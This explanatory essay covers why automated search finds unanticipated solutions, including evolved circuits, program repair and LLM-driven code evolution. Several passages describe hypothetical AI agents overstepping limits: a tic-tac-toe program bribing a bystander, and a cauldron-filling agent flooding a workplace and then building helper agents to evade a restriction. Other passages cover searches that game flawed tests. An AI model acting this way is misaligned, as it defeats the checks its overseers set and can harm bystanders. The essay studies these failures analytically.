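Thompson's genotype had 1,800 bits, so the search space contained 2^1800 configurations, or about 7 × 10^541. His run tested about 250,000 of them. Even 10^80 computers, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, each testing a billion configurations a second since the Big Bang, would have covered only about 10^106. In the weeks that the run took, an exhaustive search could have covered every genotype of about 18 bits.

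A space this large probably contains many kinds of circuit that nobody has thought of, but that alone doesn't make a search likely to end on one.

### Why counting candidates is not enough

Many configurations produce the same circuit. In Thompson's final design, about half of the 100 cells had no path to the output, and only a few of those had any effect on it. If 45 cells can take any setting without affecting the output, 810 bits are free, and about 7 × 10^243 configurations produce practically the same circuit.

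The slow oscillator that Thompson and colleagues evolved in simulation is a clearer case. Its genotype had 101 segments of 24 bits each, but the program ignored five bits in every segment. The ignored bits made the search space about 10^152 times larger without adding any new circuits. The search still progressed quickly. After about 1,200 tests, the best circuit oscillated 4,500 times more slowly than the best one at the start, although it had not yet reached the target frequency.

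A very large space can also be completely predictable. Suppose the score for an 1,800-bit string is the number of 1s in it. This space is as large as Thompson's, but anyone can name the best string in advance, and a hill climber would find it in about 13,000 evaluations. The sorting example with deletion had only 16 possible lists, yet the designer had not thought of seven of the eight that scored perfectly.

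Size does make one difference to the designers. They could have discovered the problem with the 16 lists by writing them all out, but 2^1800 configurations are too many to write out, so they can only reason about kinds of candidate and may overlook a kind.

### A simple model of the odds

The chance that a successful run ends on an unanticipated solution is one minus the share of successful runs that end on solutions the designers foresaw. If p(x) is the probability that a successful run ends on solution x, then:

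P(unanticipated) = 1 − (sum of p(x) over the foreseen solutions)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula, so it matters only if it changes the share.

For example, suppose that conventional design rules fix 10 bits of the genotype and leave the rest free, and that solutions are equally common among candidates that follow the rules and those that don't. Only one of the 1,024 possible settings of those 10 bits is conventional, so about 1 solution in 1,024 is conventional. Suppose also that the designers foresaw all the conventional solutions and no others. If the search is equally likely to end on any solution, about 99.9 percent of successful runs will end on an unanticipated one. But if it is 500 times as likely to end on each conventional solution as on each unconventional one, the share of successful runs that end on a conventional solution rises to 500 / (500 + 1,023),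 or about 33 percent.

More generally, if the rules fix k bits and the search favours each conventional solution by a factor of r, the conventional share is r / (r + 2^k − 1). The table gives this share for a few values.

| Bits fixed by the rules | No bias | 500 times as likely | A million times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 33% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 49% |
| 30 | 0.0000001% | 0.00005% | 0.09% |

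Each extra bit that the rules fix roughly halves the odds of a conventional result, so a constant bias soon makes little difference. Real design rules probably fix far more than 10 bits. If they fixed just one bit in each of the 100 cells Thompson used, only about one configuration in 10^30 would be conventional.

However, solutions need not be equally common everywhere. Engineers follow design rules partly because circuits that obey them tend to work. If a conventional configuration is 500 times as likely to be a solution as an unconventional one, the conventional share is again 33 percent, even if the search has no bias. The factor r could also be less than 1 if small random changes seldom improved conventional structures.

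The model's weak point is that r is hard to measure. Measuring it would take many runs and an agreed list of what the designers had foreseen.

### Simple outcomes come up more often

A bias toward some outputs can also grow exponentially, and may then grow as fast as the search space. Suppose a computer reads a 20-bit genotype as a program and ignores everything after the instruction to stop. If a 5-bit program produces some output, the other 15 bits can take any values, so at least 32,768 genotypes give that output. An output that needs a 15-bit program may have only 32. Random genotypes would then produce the simpler output about a thousand times as often.

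Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, argue that something similar holds for many encodings that aren't programs. If P(x) is the probability that a random input produces output x, their approximate upper limit is:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K(x) − b)

K(x) is the complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that prints x. No procedure can calculate this length for every x, so it is estimated from how well x compresses. The constants a and b depend on the encoding but not on x.

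One of Dingle and colleagues' tests used RNA, a molecule whose sequence of chemical letters determines how it folds. There are about 10^33 sequences of 55 letters but only about 10^13 folded shapes. Half of the sequences fold into fewer than 0.1 percent of the shapes, and these common shapes are simple. The value of a was 0.32, so ten more units of complexity lower the limit on a shape's probability about ninefold. They found the same pattern in a model of daily biological rhythms, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* adds protein structures and deep neural networks to the list.

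The argument holds only if there are many more inputs than outputs, the number of outputs is large, and the encoding is itself simple and nonlinear. It also does not apply to encodings whose outputs look random but come from a short rule, such as the digits of π, because compression would overestimate their complexity.

The requirement for a simple encoding matters in practice. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit inputs by a 32 × 32 table of randomly chosen 1s and −1s, then converted each result to a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. Over half of the inputs again led to a tiny fraction of the outputs, but these outputs were no simpler than the rest. When they instead built the table by repeatedly shifting one simple row, the preference for simple outputs returned. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that it is still unclear which systems have this bias.

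Simplicity bias weakens the counting argument, because complicated designs may make up nearly all of a search space and still come up rarely. But the formula limits only the probability of each individual output, so complex outputs can still be common as a group. If each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of a given output but doubles the number of outputs, complex outputs are as likely in total as simple ones.

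These results also concern random sampling. In a search, the bias affects only which candidates mutation tends to produce, and which of them survive depends on the score. An encoding like the one Miller used for logic circuits probably favours small circuits, because most of its genotypes leave most of the available gates unconnected.

Designers can fail to foresee even very simple solutions. GenProg's users didn't anticipate an empty list as output or a program that only sleeps, though both are about as simple as a solution can be. Simplicity bias should therefore make elaborate surprises rarer, but it may make trivial ones more common.

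### Designs that engineers leave out

Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, put forward three hypotheses about the set of all possible electronic circuits:

1. Conventional design methods stay within limited regions of this space and never consider most of it.
2. Evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the other regions, where there may be better designs.
3. Evolutionary algorithms can in practice produce designs that lie outside the reach of conventional methods and are in some sense better.

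They conclude that the first two are true and call the third "a good working one". The first is almost true by definition, because a design rule excludes every circuit that breaks it. The tone circuit is enough to establish the first half of the second, which needs only one example.

The other evidence comes from the wall-avoiding robot. An engineer would normally give such a robot a clocked timer for each sonar, a central controller that calculates the motor speeds, and another clocked circuit that turns those speeds into pulses for the motors. The evolved controller was not divided into these parts. The search set the clock's frequency and determined whether each signal was synchronized to the clock or passed straight through.

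In their 1995 account, Thompson and colleagues compared this arrangement with two restricted ones. When every signal had to wait for the clock, all three runs failed. When no signal waited, three runs each produced a recognisable wall-avoider, but a much worse one than the search found when each signal could be set either way. One of the successful controllers had a 9-hertz clock. Both motor signals and one of the two internal signals waited for it, while the other internal signal and both sonar signals did not, a mixture that neither restricted space contains.

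The robot experiment shows that a small reduction in the search space can remove the good solutions, since each restriction fixed only a few bits. However, there were only three runs of each kind, and the controller was very small.

Whether the third hypothesis holds depends on what counts as better. The tone circuit was probably smaller than a conventional one, but it began to make mistakes outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. In 1999 Thompson and colleagues expected to see radically unconventional circuits with practical uses before long. The clearest improvements described earlier, the 23-gate multiplier and the ST5 antenna, came from narrower search spaces.

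### Constrained and unconstrained search

Engineers can usually analyse a design found in a narrow, conventional search space, and they often know beforehand that the space contains one that works. A wider space may yield a better design, but engineers are less sure how it will behave in conditions the search did not test.

A larger space isn't always harder to search. For random guessing, the expected number of trials depends on the proportion of candidates that work. If a space becomes a thousand times larger and contains a thousand times as many solutions, guessing takes as long as before. Enlarging the space can help a local search by adding routes to a solution, or hinder it by adding candidates that don't lead to one.

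*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, by Yudkowsky, gives a small example of a narrow search space. A program has to learn which days somebody plays tennis. The sky has three possible values, and temperature, humidity and wind have two each, so there are 24 kinds of day. A rule assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible rules. If the program considers only rules that require particular values for some attributes and ignore the others, there are 109, counting the rule that assigns no to every kind of day.

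If each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules, seven examples are enough to choose among the 109. A program that considers every possible rule must see all 24 kinds of day, because the answer for any unseen day could still be yes or no. But the 109 rules do not include "play when it is sunny or warm". If that is the correct rule, a program limited to the 109 will never find it, however many examples it sees.

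Some encodings compromise between the two extremes. Thompson, in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, accepts that control over every detail of the hardware implies a vast search space. He suggests building a circuit from repeated blocks, so that the search can still adjust the details of a block. If the 100 cells of the tone circuit had been ten copies of one 10-cell block, the genotype would have shrunk from 1,800 bits to 180, and the space to about 10^54 configurations. This space would almost certainly have excluded the circuit Thompson found, which had no modular structure.

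Another compromise is to keep a large search space but start from a conventional design, as Vassilev and Miller did with their multiplier. This probably makes the result more conventional than a random start would.

### Search space and search method in program discovery

Recent work has compared the effect of the search space with that of the search method in systems that use a language model to search for programs. The model writes programs, an automatic check scores them, and the model then writes new versions of some of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known of these systems.

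Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much the elaborate parts of systems like AlphaEvolve contribute. They compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. The first simple method asks the model for a solution about 2,000 times and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model three randomly chosen programs from the previous round that ran successfully. Neither uses scores to decide what goes into the next prompt. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six.

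Changing the search space had a larger effect than improving the search. One problem is to find a function that minimises a certain quantity. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with functions built from four terms. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521 with the same four terms. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. This gain was more than ten times as large as the gain from better searching. The rescaling also made the problem easier to optimise, so the larger space may not account for the whole gain.

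They also artificially narrowed the search space of three of the problems. In one, the task is to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Good packings include circles with a radius of about 0.13. With the radius limited to 0.1, every method stopped at a total of 2.514. Without the limit, the three methods reached totals between 2.632 and 2.636. The choice of method therefore changed the total by less than 0.2 percent, while the limit lowered it by nearly 5 percent. Some drop was inevitable because the limit excludes the best packings, and a milder limit would have caused a smaller one. The experiment also shows that the simple and complex methods all reached the same ceiling.

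Advice in the prompt can change the results without changing the search space. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known circle packing in three runs out of three when the prompt contained expert hints, and in one out of three when it didn't. The same programs were possible in both cases, so in terms of the share model, the hints changed the bias. But with the same hints, both simple methods found worse packings than they had without them.

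The search method and the budget still matter on some problems. One of the nine is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, while none of the three methods got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve's search probably used a larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap may not be due to the method alone.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) found clearer differences between methods. It tested hill climbing in which a language model proposes the changes. The model writes 64 or 512 edits of the current best program, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well, so the search accepts neutral changes. The paper compared this method with repeatedly editing the original program and with methods that alter the model's weights.

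They tried three of the same problems, running each method three times. On circle packing, only versions of hill climbing reached the top scores, and the best run beat the previous published record, though by less than one part in 100 million. On a problem about the overlap between a function and its complement, hill climbing beat AlphaEvolve's result. On the third, about sums and differences of whole numbers, the methods did about equally well, and the best result was below AlphaEvolve's.

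Beck and colleagues also removed the initial program and the problem-specific instructions. This made no difference to the best circle packing but clearly worsened the results on the overlap problem. The relative importance of the search method and the starting information therefore varies by problem.

Both groups measured how good the best solution was, not how often it was unanticipated. Their results are still relevant because people chose what the automatic check would accept. No search could have found an eight-term function while the problem allowed only four terms. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that these systems are less open-ended than they appear, since the most important choices remain fixed.

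Within those limits, a language model could in principle write any program, but it is far more likely to write some than others. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes the model as generating candidates from a constrained region of the full program space. *SeaEvo* (2026) keeps written descriptions of strategies as well as the usual programs and scores. In its case studies, this moved the search from small refinements of one algorithm towards different families of algorithms, although the set of possible programs was the same.

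## Why do some solutions surprise us more than others?

How much a solution surprises us depends on what we expected as well as on the size of the search space. In *Surprise Search*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis distinguish surprise from novelty. A novel solution differs from earlier solutions, while a surprising one differs from what someone predicted. Someone unfamiliar with the ST5 antenna project would therefore have more reason to be surprised by the result than the engineers, who had chosen to search among bent wires.

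The observer can even be a program. Gravina and colleagues evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. Their program used earlier generations to predict where the robots would end up, and it rewarded those that finished far from the predicted places. On two mazes, this search reached the goal more often than one that rewarded robots for getting close to the goal.

### The design, observation and surprise test

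In the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in man-made systems, often described surprising results as "emergent". In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that people were overusing the word and sometimes stopped looking for causes once they had applied it. They proposed a test with three conditions:

1. Design: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
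2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the overall behaviour of the running system, in a different language L2.
3. Surprise: the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right, and when it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. After a very large number of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. The rules contain no instruction to build a highway, and people who know them are still surprised to see one, so the ant passes their test.

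A robot with one program for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls follows walls without being instructed to, but it fails the test. Luc Steels had called this behaviour emergent because neither program uses the robot's distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues replied that anyone who knows the two programs can easily work out what the robot will do.

They add that people are easily surprised, so a surprise should be judged by how long it lasts once the observer thinks about the design. GenProg's empty list stops being puzzling as soon as one remembers what the tests checked. The tone circuit is a much stronger case, because Thompson and Layzell knew the whole design and still could not fully explain its behaviour.

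How surprising a result seems can depend on the observer. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules will form a flock, part around an obstacle and come together again. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987, according to Ronald and colleagues, but the technique became so common in computer graphics that it may no longer surprise anyone. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who define emergence as a departure from the observer's model should write down their expectations beforehand.

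### Improbable results and results that change minds

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Some measure how puzzling an observation is, while others measure how much it changes the observer's beliefs.

The simplest measure of surprise is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the observer's forecast gave the event. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

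Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure the change in belief instead. If P(M) is the observer's confidence in hypothesis M before seeing the data D, and P(M|D) is the confidence afterwards, the surprise is:

S = sum over all M of P(M|D) · log₂( P(M|D) / P(M) )

They call the unit a "wow". Data that leave every belief unchanged score zero, however improbable they were.

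Suppose a programmer is about to run a search for a sorting program and is 90 percent sure that the tests are sound. If they are sound, the search has a 99.9 percent chance of returning an ordinary sorting program and a 0.1 percent chance of returning a kind the programmer has never thought of. If the tests have a gap, each outcome has a 50 percent chance. Suppose there are a million ordinary programs, all equally likely.

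| Result | Surprisal | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| One particular ordinary program | 20 bits | 0.02 wows |
| The same program, described only as "an ordinary one" | 0.08 bits | 0.02 wows |
| Something the programmer had never thought of | 4.3 bits | 3.1 wows |

The particular ordinary program was extremely improbable, but only because there were a million like it, and the programmer learns very little about the tests from finding it. Although the strange program was much more probable, finding it lowers the programmer's confidence in the tests from 90 percent to under 2 percent.

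Unlike the change in belief, the surprisal of an ordinary program also depends on how precisely the programmer describes it. Unanticipated solutions are defined by kind for a similar reason.

Itti and Baldi tested their measure of surprise by tracking the eyes of eight people watching video clips. About 72 percent of gaze shifts went to places that scored above average for surprise. For places that all four viewers of a clip looked at, the figure was 84 percent. The measure predicted gaze better than the five alternatives they tried. However, it used only simple visual features such as colour and motion, so the experiment is weak evidence about how engineers react to a circuit.

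Both measures also require the forecast to give the result some probability. Otherwise the surprisal is infinite and the formula for updating beliefs divides by zero. The programmer in the example had set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which people rarely do explicitly.

In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane propose instead that people judge surprise by how hard an event is to explain. Michael Jackson's death surprised people more than Margaret Thatcher's, for example, because she was old and known to be ill. Across eight experiments, the difficulty of explaining an outcome best predicted how surprising people found it.

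Their account fits the difference between Sims's falling creatures, which can be explained in one sentence, and the tone circuit. Research they review also suggests that a surprising outcome seems inevitable once people find a good explanation for it, which may be why the falling creatures seem obvious now.

### Rich domains

Some problems are small enough for people to consider every option. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if it is too large and irregular for us to search fully and its known rules do not let us bound what can be achieved in it. In a rich domain, a system may be what Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls cognitively uncontainable, meaning that we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or sharply predict what it can and cannot do.

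How much a solution surprises us depends on both the observer and the domain. A novice cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it will not do anything outside the game.

The rules of tic-tac-toe allow little variety. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and people can learn to play perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw against them.

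A game of tic-tac-toe on a physical computer is different, because the computer is part of a much more complicated world. Yudkowsky imagines a program that makes its transistors act as a radio, connects to the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. No hill climber could plan this, but Layzell's search did make a radio out of transistors, because it could rewire them. A search that could change only a table of tic-tac-toe moves would have almost no way to use the same physics.

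Well-understood rules can still set limits on a large domain. The page *strong uncontainability* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. We know enough chemistry to be confident that no intelligence could do it. But if a search for recipes used a faulty gold detector as its fitness function, it might well find one that set off the detector without making gold.

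### Greater intelligence or a different place to look

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why people may fail to predict what a system will do. The first is that the system may be more intelligent than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making the same moves. The second is that the system may search parts of the space that people find hard to handle, which can make it unpredictable even if it is less capable than people overall. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be seen as examples of the second.

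The cases described so far support him. Thompson's genetic algorithm contained no theory of electronics and succeeded by testing configurations that an engineer would rarely have thought worth trying. AlphaGo's Move 37 is closer to the Deep Blue case, because AlphaGo was better at Go than the people watching.

*Belief in Intelligence* points out that a spectator who cannot guess the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves can still predict that he will win, because the spectator knows his goal and how skilled he is. People also know a hill climber's goal, but they can't be as confident that it will succeed. Most of the three-bit multiplier runs, for example, never produced a correct circuit. The safest prediction is that a hill climber's score will not get worse, provided the measurements are reliable.

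### Solutions that nobody would recognise

Failing to think of a solution is different from failing to see that it would work. Yudkowsky uses the term *strong* cognitive uncontainability only for cases where a system uses facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its solution as good even if we saw it in advance. In his example, someone in the 11th century wants to cool a house. They would understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

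We can apply the same idea to the evolved designs by asking whether an expert who saw a design before anyone ran it would expect it to score well.

| Solution | Would the expert expect a good score? | Can experts explain it now? |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg's empty list | Yes, if they knew what the tests checked | Yes |
| 26-gate multiplier | Yes, after checking all 64 pairs of inputs | Partly |
| Layzell's radio | Only if they knew about the signals from the PCs | Mostly |
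| Thompson's tone circuit | No | Partly |

Nobody has run this test, so the entries in the middle column are judgements. The evidence is strongest for the tone circuit. A simulation of it and a rebuilt copy both failed, so an expert working from the logic diagram would have expected the original to fail too.

The radio is less extreme because it relied on known physics, and the missing information was about the laboratory. An engineer who knew what the PCs were emitting, and remembered that an open switch has a finite impedance, could in principle have worked out why the circuit would score well. An engineer who had only the wiring diagram would have seen what looked like a failed oscillator.

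Neither case fits Yudkowsky's definition exactly, because he describes an agent that knows something we don't. Thompson's search used no knowledge of silicon and only kept the configurations that scored better. A search therefore doesn't need more knowledge than people have to produce a design they would not recognise as working.

### Why people overlook options

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that the brain finds solutions by searching for ones it would like, and never generates most of the rest. Before the mid-1960s, some biologists expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Michael Wade later created the very unusual laboratory conditions in which selection favours whole groups. His adult beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to restrain their breeding. Yudkowsky argues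 that people wouldn't think of cannibalism as a way for their own tribe to cope with scarcity, whereas natural selection has no preference against it.

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* applies this argument to goals for AI systems, where overlooked options can lead to unforeseen maxima. Someone trying to open a stuck jar does not consider dynamite. The page also suggests that people skip options that break the patterns of ordinary experience, whether or not they would dislike the result. It further suggests that people stop once they notice that their preferred option would raise the score, without asking whether another would raise it more.

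The page itself raises the obvious objection that people can search for things they don't want, since chess players regularly find moves they hope their opponent will miss. It replies that this may take a deliberate effort to adopt the opponent's point of view, and that people may not make the effort, or may be bad at it when the goal is unlike any human one.

These explanations rest on argument, not experimental evidence. Wade's beetle experiment shows that the biologists missed an option, but not why. Foster and Keane's experiments measured how surprised people were by outcomes, not which options they had thought of beforehand. Arbital itself calls its explanations psychologizing.

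The evolved designs give some reason to doubt that preference is the whole explanation. It could explain why the empty list was surprising, since nobody wanted it. But the experimenters were glad to have the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows and the program that counted its steps along the food trail, so preference can't easily explain why those were surprising. The two designs were odd, and people had thought a perfect score on the food trail impossible. The tone circuit has a simpler explanation still, since Thompson could hardly have thought of using an effect that nobody has yet identified.

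### Does the surprise wear off?

*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) describes an imaginary engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. The robot picks up 72 percent of the items, which delights the client. The engineer is amazed because nobody can fully explain the result in terms of the robot's sensors and motors. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning your own surprise birthday party, since the engineer had expected the method to produce something that worked without being understood.

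*Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* uses "unsurprise" for what engineers want from a mail cart that follows a painted line, and "surprising surprise" for a result that leaves the observer completely taken aback. According to the paper, surprising surprises in engineering are nearly always unpleasant. Its example is a face scanner that recognises 98.5 percent of faces in the laboratory but 2.3 percent at the city hall where it is installed, because the lighting is different.

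Ronald and Sipper expect surprise to fade as engineers gain experience with a method, perhaps over years. This seems to have happened with evolutionary search and related methods. People who work with them now expect a search to exploit gaps in its score, and some researchers, such as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, plant loopholes on purpose.

However, people can come to expect strange solutions without knowing what they will be. Suppose the programmer in the earlier example has learned from experience and starts out 90 percent sure that the tests have a gap. A strange program then causes only 0.15 wows of surprise instead of 3.1. The search is just as likely as before to return one, and the programmer still doesn't know where the gap is.

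## Do better tests and tighter constraints remove the surprises?

An engineer who suspects a gap in the tests, but doesn't know where it is, can vary the tests to make the gap harder to exploit. Thompson planned to do this for the tone circuit, which worked perfectly only near the temperature at which it had evolved. He would score each candidate on several chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit fitted to a single chip would score badly.

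### Testing on several chips at once

Thompson first listed the conditions that might change when somebody used a circuit elsewhere, including temperature, supply voltage, variations in manufacture, nearby electronics and the circuit's position on the chip. He called the range of conditions a circuit had to tolerate its operational envelope. Whitley and colleagues describe the Evolvatron, the apparatus he built to apply these conditions during a search. He let the final population of the original run evolve further on five chips held at the limits of the envelope. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

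Thompson and Layzell published a more thorough attempt in 2000, which *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva and Floriano, 2009) describes in detail. The task was again to separate tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz. Every candidate ran on four XC6216 chips with different manufacturers, temperatures and power supplies, and occupied a different region of each chip. This time they also supplied a 6-megahertz clock, which was optional for each cell.

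If there are T test tones and iₜ is the average output during tone t, the score on chip c is:

E_c = (1/2T) · | sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz tones − sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz tones | − P_c

The candidate's overall score is the lowest of its four values of E_c. Suppose one circuit scores 1 on three chips and 0 on the fourth, while another scores 0.7 on all four. The first has the higher average, but the second gets the better overall score because its lowest value is 0.7 rather than 0.

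P_c is a penalty for glitches. A counter recorded how often the output fell from high to low during each tone. Every fall after the first reduced the score in proportion to a weight, which started at zero, presumably so that the penalty would not eliminate rough early circuits that were beginning to separate the tones.

The search was close to hill climbing. It kept one parent and made three random changes to produce each new candidate. The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted transition, and it still worked when the temperature fell to −50 °C. Its one weakness was that the output took several input cycles to respond to a change of tone, instead of the ideal half cycle.

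Unlike the first tone circuit, this one also worked in a digital simulation without fine adjustment of the simulator, so it didn't depend on an unidentified property of the silicon. The new tests had made the circuit dependable, but its design was still odd. Three cells distinguish the two tones by oscillating differently for each, and the others mostly delay the signal that returns to those three. The simulation also contained many brief signals of a kind that digital designers normally avoid. Silva and Floriano write that nobody yet fully understands the circuit's behaviour.

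The clock may be partly responsible for the result, since a crystal outside the chips keeps much steadier time than the chips' own components. A run with the clock but only one chip would have helped to separate the effect of the clock from the effect of using several chips.

Varying the test conditions doesn't help if every test has the same fault. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports FPGA oscillators that met the scoring criterion by running at a harmonic, a multiple of the frequency the experimenters wanted. A meter that samples too slowly can give the same reading for both frequencies, and using it on four chips would repeat the error on each one. The oscillators were also sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip, and testing on several chips can catch that kind of fault.

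Varying the inputs has been less successful than varying the physical conditions. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a three-bit multiplier while testing only some of the 64 possible pairs of numbers. They never got a circuit that worked for every pair, even when they drew new random pairs in each generation. A chip that works at two temperatures will often work at those in between, but a circuit that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly may still get 3 by 6 wrong.

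Another approach is to repeat the search when conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes circuits that redesign themselves during operation, intended for missions with temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C. Adrian Stoica and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that circuits evolved under ordinary conditions deteriorated or failed at extreme temperatures. Evolving them again at those temperatures restored them in every case they tried. Repeating the search during a mission requires a reliable way to score circuits on the spacecraft, and any gap in the scoring would be present there too.

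### Noise in simulations

A controller evolved for a simulated robot may depend on a detail that the programmer invented, and then fail on the real robot. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) sets out conditions under which controllers should transfer to the real robot. Jakobi divides a simulation into features that correspond to something real and features that the programmer had to invent. The invented features must vary at random from trial to trial, so that no controller can score reliably by using them. The real features must also vary somewhat, because the simulation won't model them exactly.

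For example, a simulated sensor might always read 0.37 in a corner because the programmer chose that number. A controller could learn to turn whenever the sensor reads 0.37. If the number changes in every trial, this trick will usually fail. Even a trick that works in half of all trials has about one chance in a million of working 20 times in a row.

Jakobi used this method to evolve controllers for a robot at Sussex that had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. The controllers that scored reliably in simulation were extremely robust on the real robot, even in very noisy conditions.

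According to *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, controllers do best when the simulated noise matches the real noise, and too much simulated noise is better than too little.

In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits on a physical 16 by 16 array of transistors connected to a simulated robot. They measured how the real robot's motors and infrared sensors responded and added matching noise to the simulation. The evolved circuits then controlled the real robot without any loss of performance, although its camera was deliberately poor. A search like this can still use unexpected properties of the transistors, because they are real, but it has much less opportunity to use mistakes in the simulation.

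Stoica's group had the opposite problem with some of its circuits, which worked on hardware but not in simulation. The group began testing some candidates in each generation on hardware and others in simulation, so that a design had to work in both to keep succeeding. This rule would have eliminated the first tone circuit, which never worked in simulation. The group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two settings, as a way to look for new effects.

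Noise can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. Sims's tall creatures would have fallen over in a noisy simulation too, because tall structures also fall in reality. The programmer also has to decide which features of the simulation are dependable, and the search can still exploit a feature that exists only in the simulation if the programmer forgets to vary it.

### Restricting the search to conventional designs

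Designers can exclude designs that allow unwanted dependence instead of testing for it. In the 1990s, researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved logic circuits in simulation and forbade feedback loops. Without loops, the final output depends only on the present input, regardless of the speed of individual gates. A circuit that works in simulation should therefore work on any chip of that type, provided the gates have time to settle.

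A smaller search space prevents surprises only if it excludes their cause. Before evolving an oscillator, Whitley and colleagues simplified their chip, whose logic blocks each have 864 configuration bits. They removed the long wires, let each block take signals from at most two neighbours, and allowed it a single logic function. But the circuits still had no clock and could depend on exact delays, so the evolved oscillator failed on other chips.

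Restrictions can also remove good solutions or make them harder to find. Making every signal wait for a clock removed good solutions for the wall-avoiding robot. The Tsukuba group tried building circuits from larger blocks, which shortens the genotype. Thompson objected that each mutation then changes more of the circuit's behaviour, leaving fewer small improvements for the search to follow. In the extreme case, the search would do no better than random guessing.

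A conventional search space can still contain surprises, such as the multipliers with fewer gates. Those surprises were harmless because anyone could verify the circuits by testing all 64 pairs of inputs. It therefore seems sensible to choose restrictions that make a design easy to check, even if the design is unfamiliar. The four-chip experiment achieved some of the same reliability without restricting the circuits at all, but its evidence is weaker. Thompson and Layzell knew only that their circuit worked in the conditions they had tested, whereas a manufacturer guarantees that a properly clocked circuit will work over a stated range of conditions.

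### Changing the score after an unwanted result

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that forbidding an unwanted solution and running the search again will often fail. In its main example, somebody tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, and the agent floods the workplace. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to move the water.

This is the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument. Whatever made the forbidden solution score well probably makes similar solutions score well too. If the search can reach them, the best remaining option is likely to be similar to the excluded one. The page adds an observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Forbidding one extreme then leaves others available.

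The sorting example is small enough to show this in detail. The table starts from the seven incomplete lists that score perfectly when the program can delete items.

| Added rule | Wrong lists that still get a perfect score |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| The list must not be empty | 6 |
| The list must have at least two items | 3 |
| The list must have three items | 0 |

The last rule works only because the program can't copy items. If it could, ten lists of three items would be in order, including [1,1,1], and nine of them would be wrong. A better rule requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This excludes every list that is in order but wrong, whatever changes the program can make, because it adds the requirement that the original score left out.

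In practice, experimenters have ruled out one kind of unwanted solution and still got another. When Krcah changed the score for jumping, motionless towers stopped winning, but falling poles won instead. Physicists working with Punch corrected their energy model for carbon atoms, but the next results broke a different physical law. Layzell set a minimum frequency of 60 hertz, which excluded mains hum but not radio signals.

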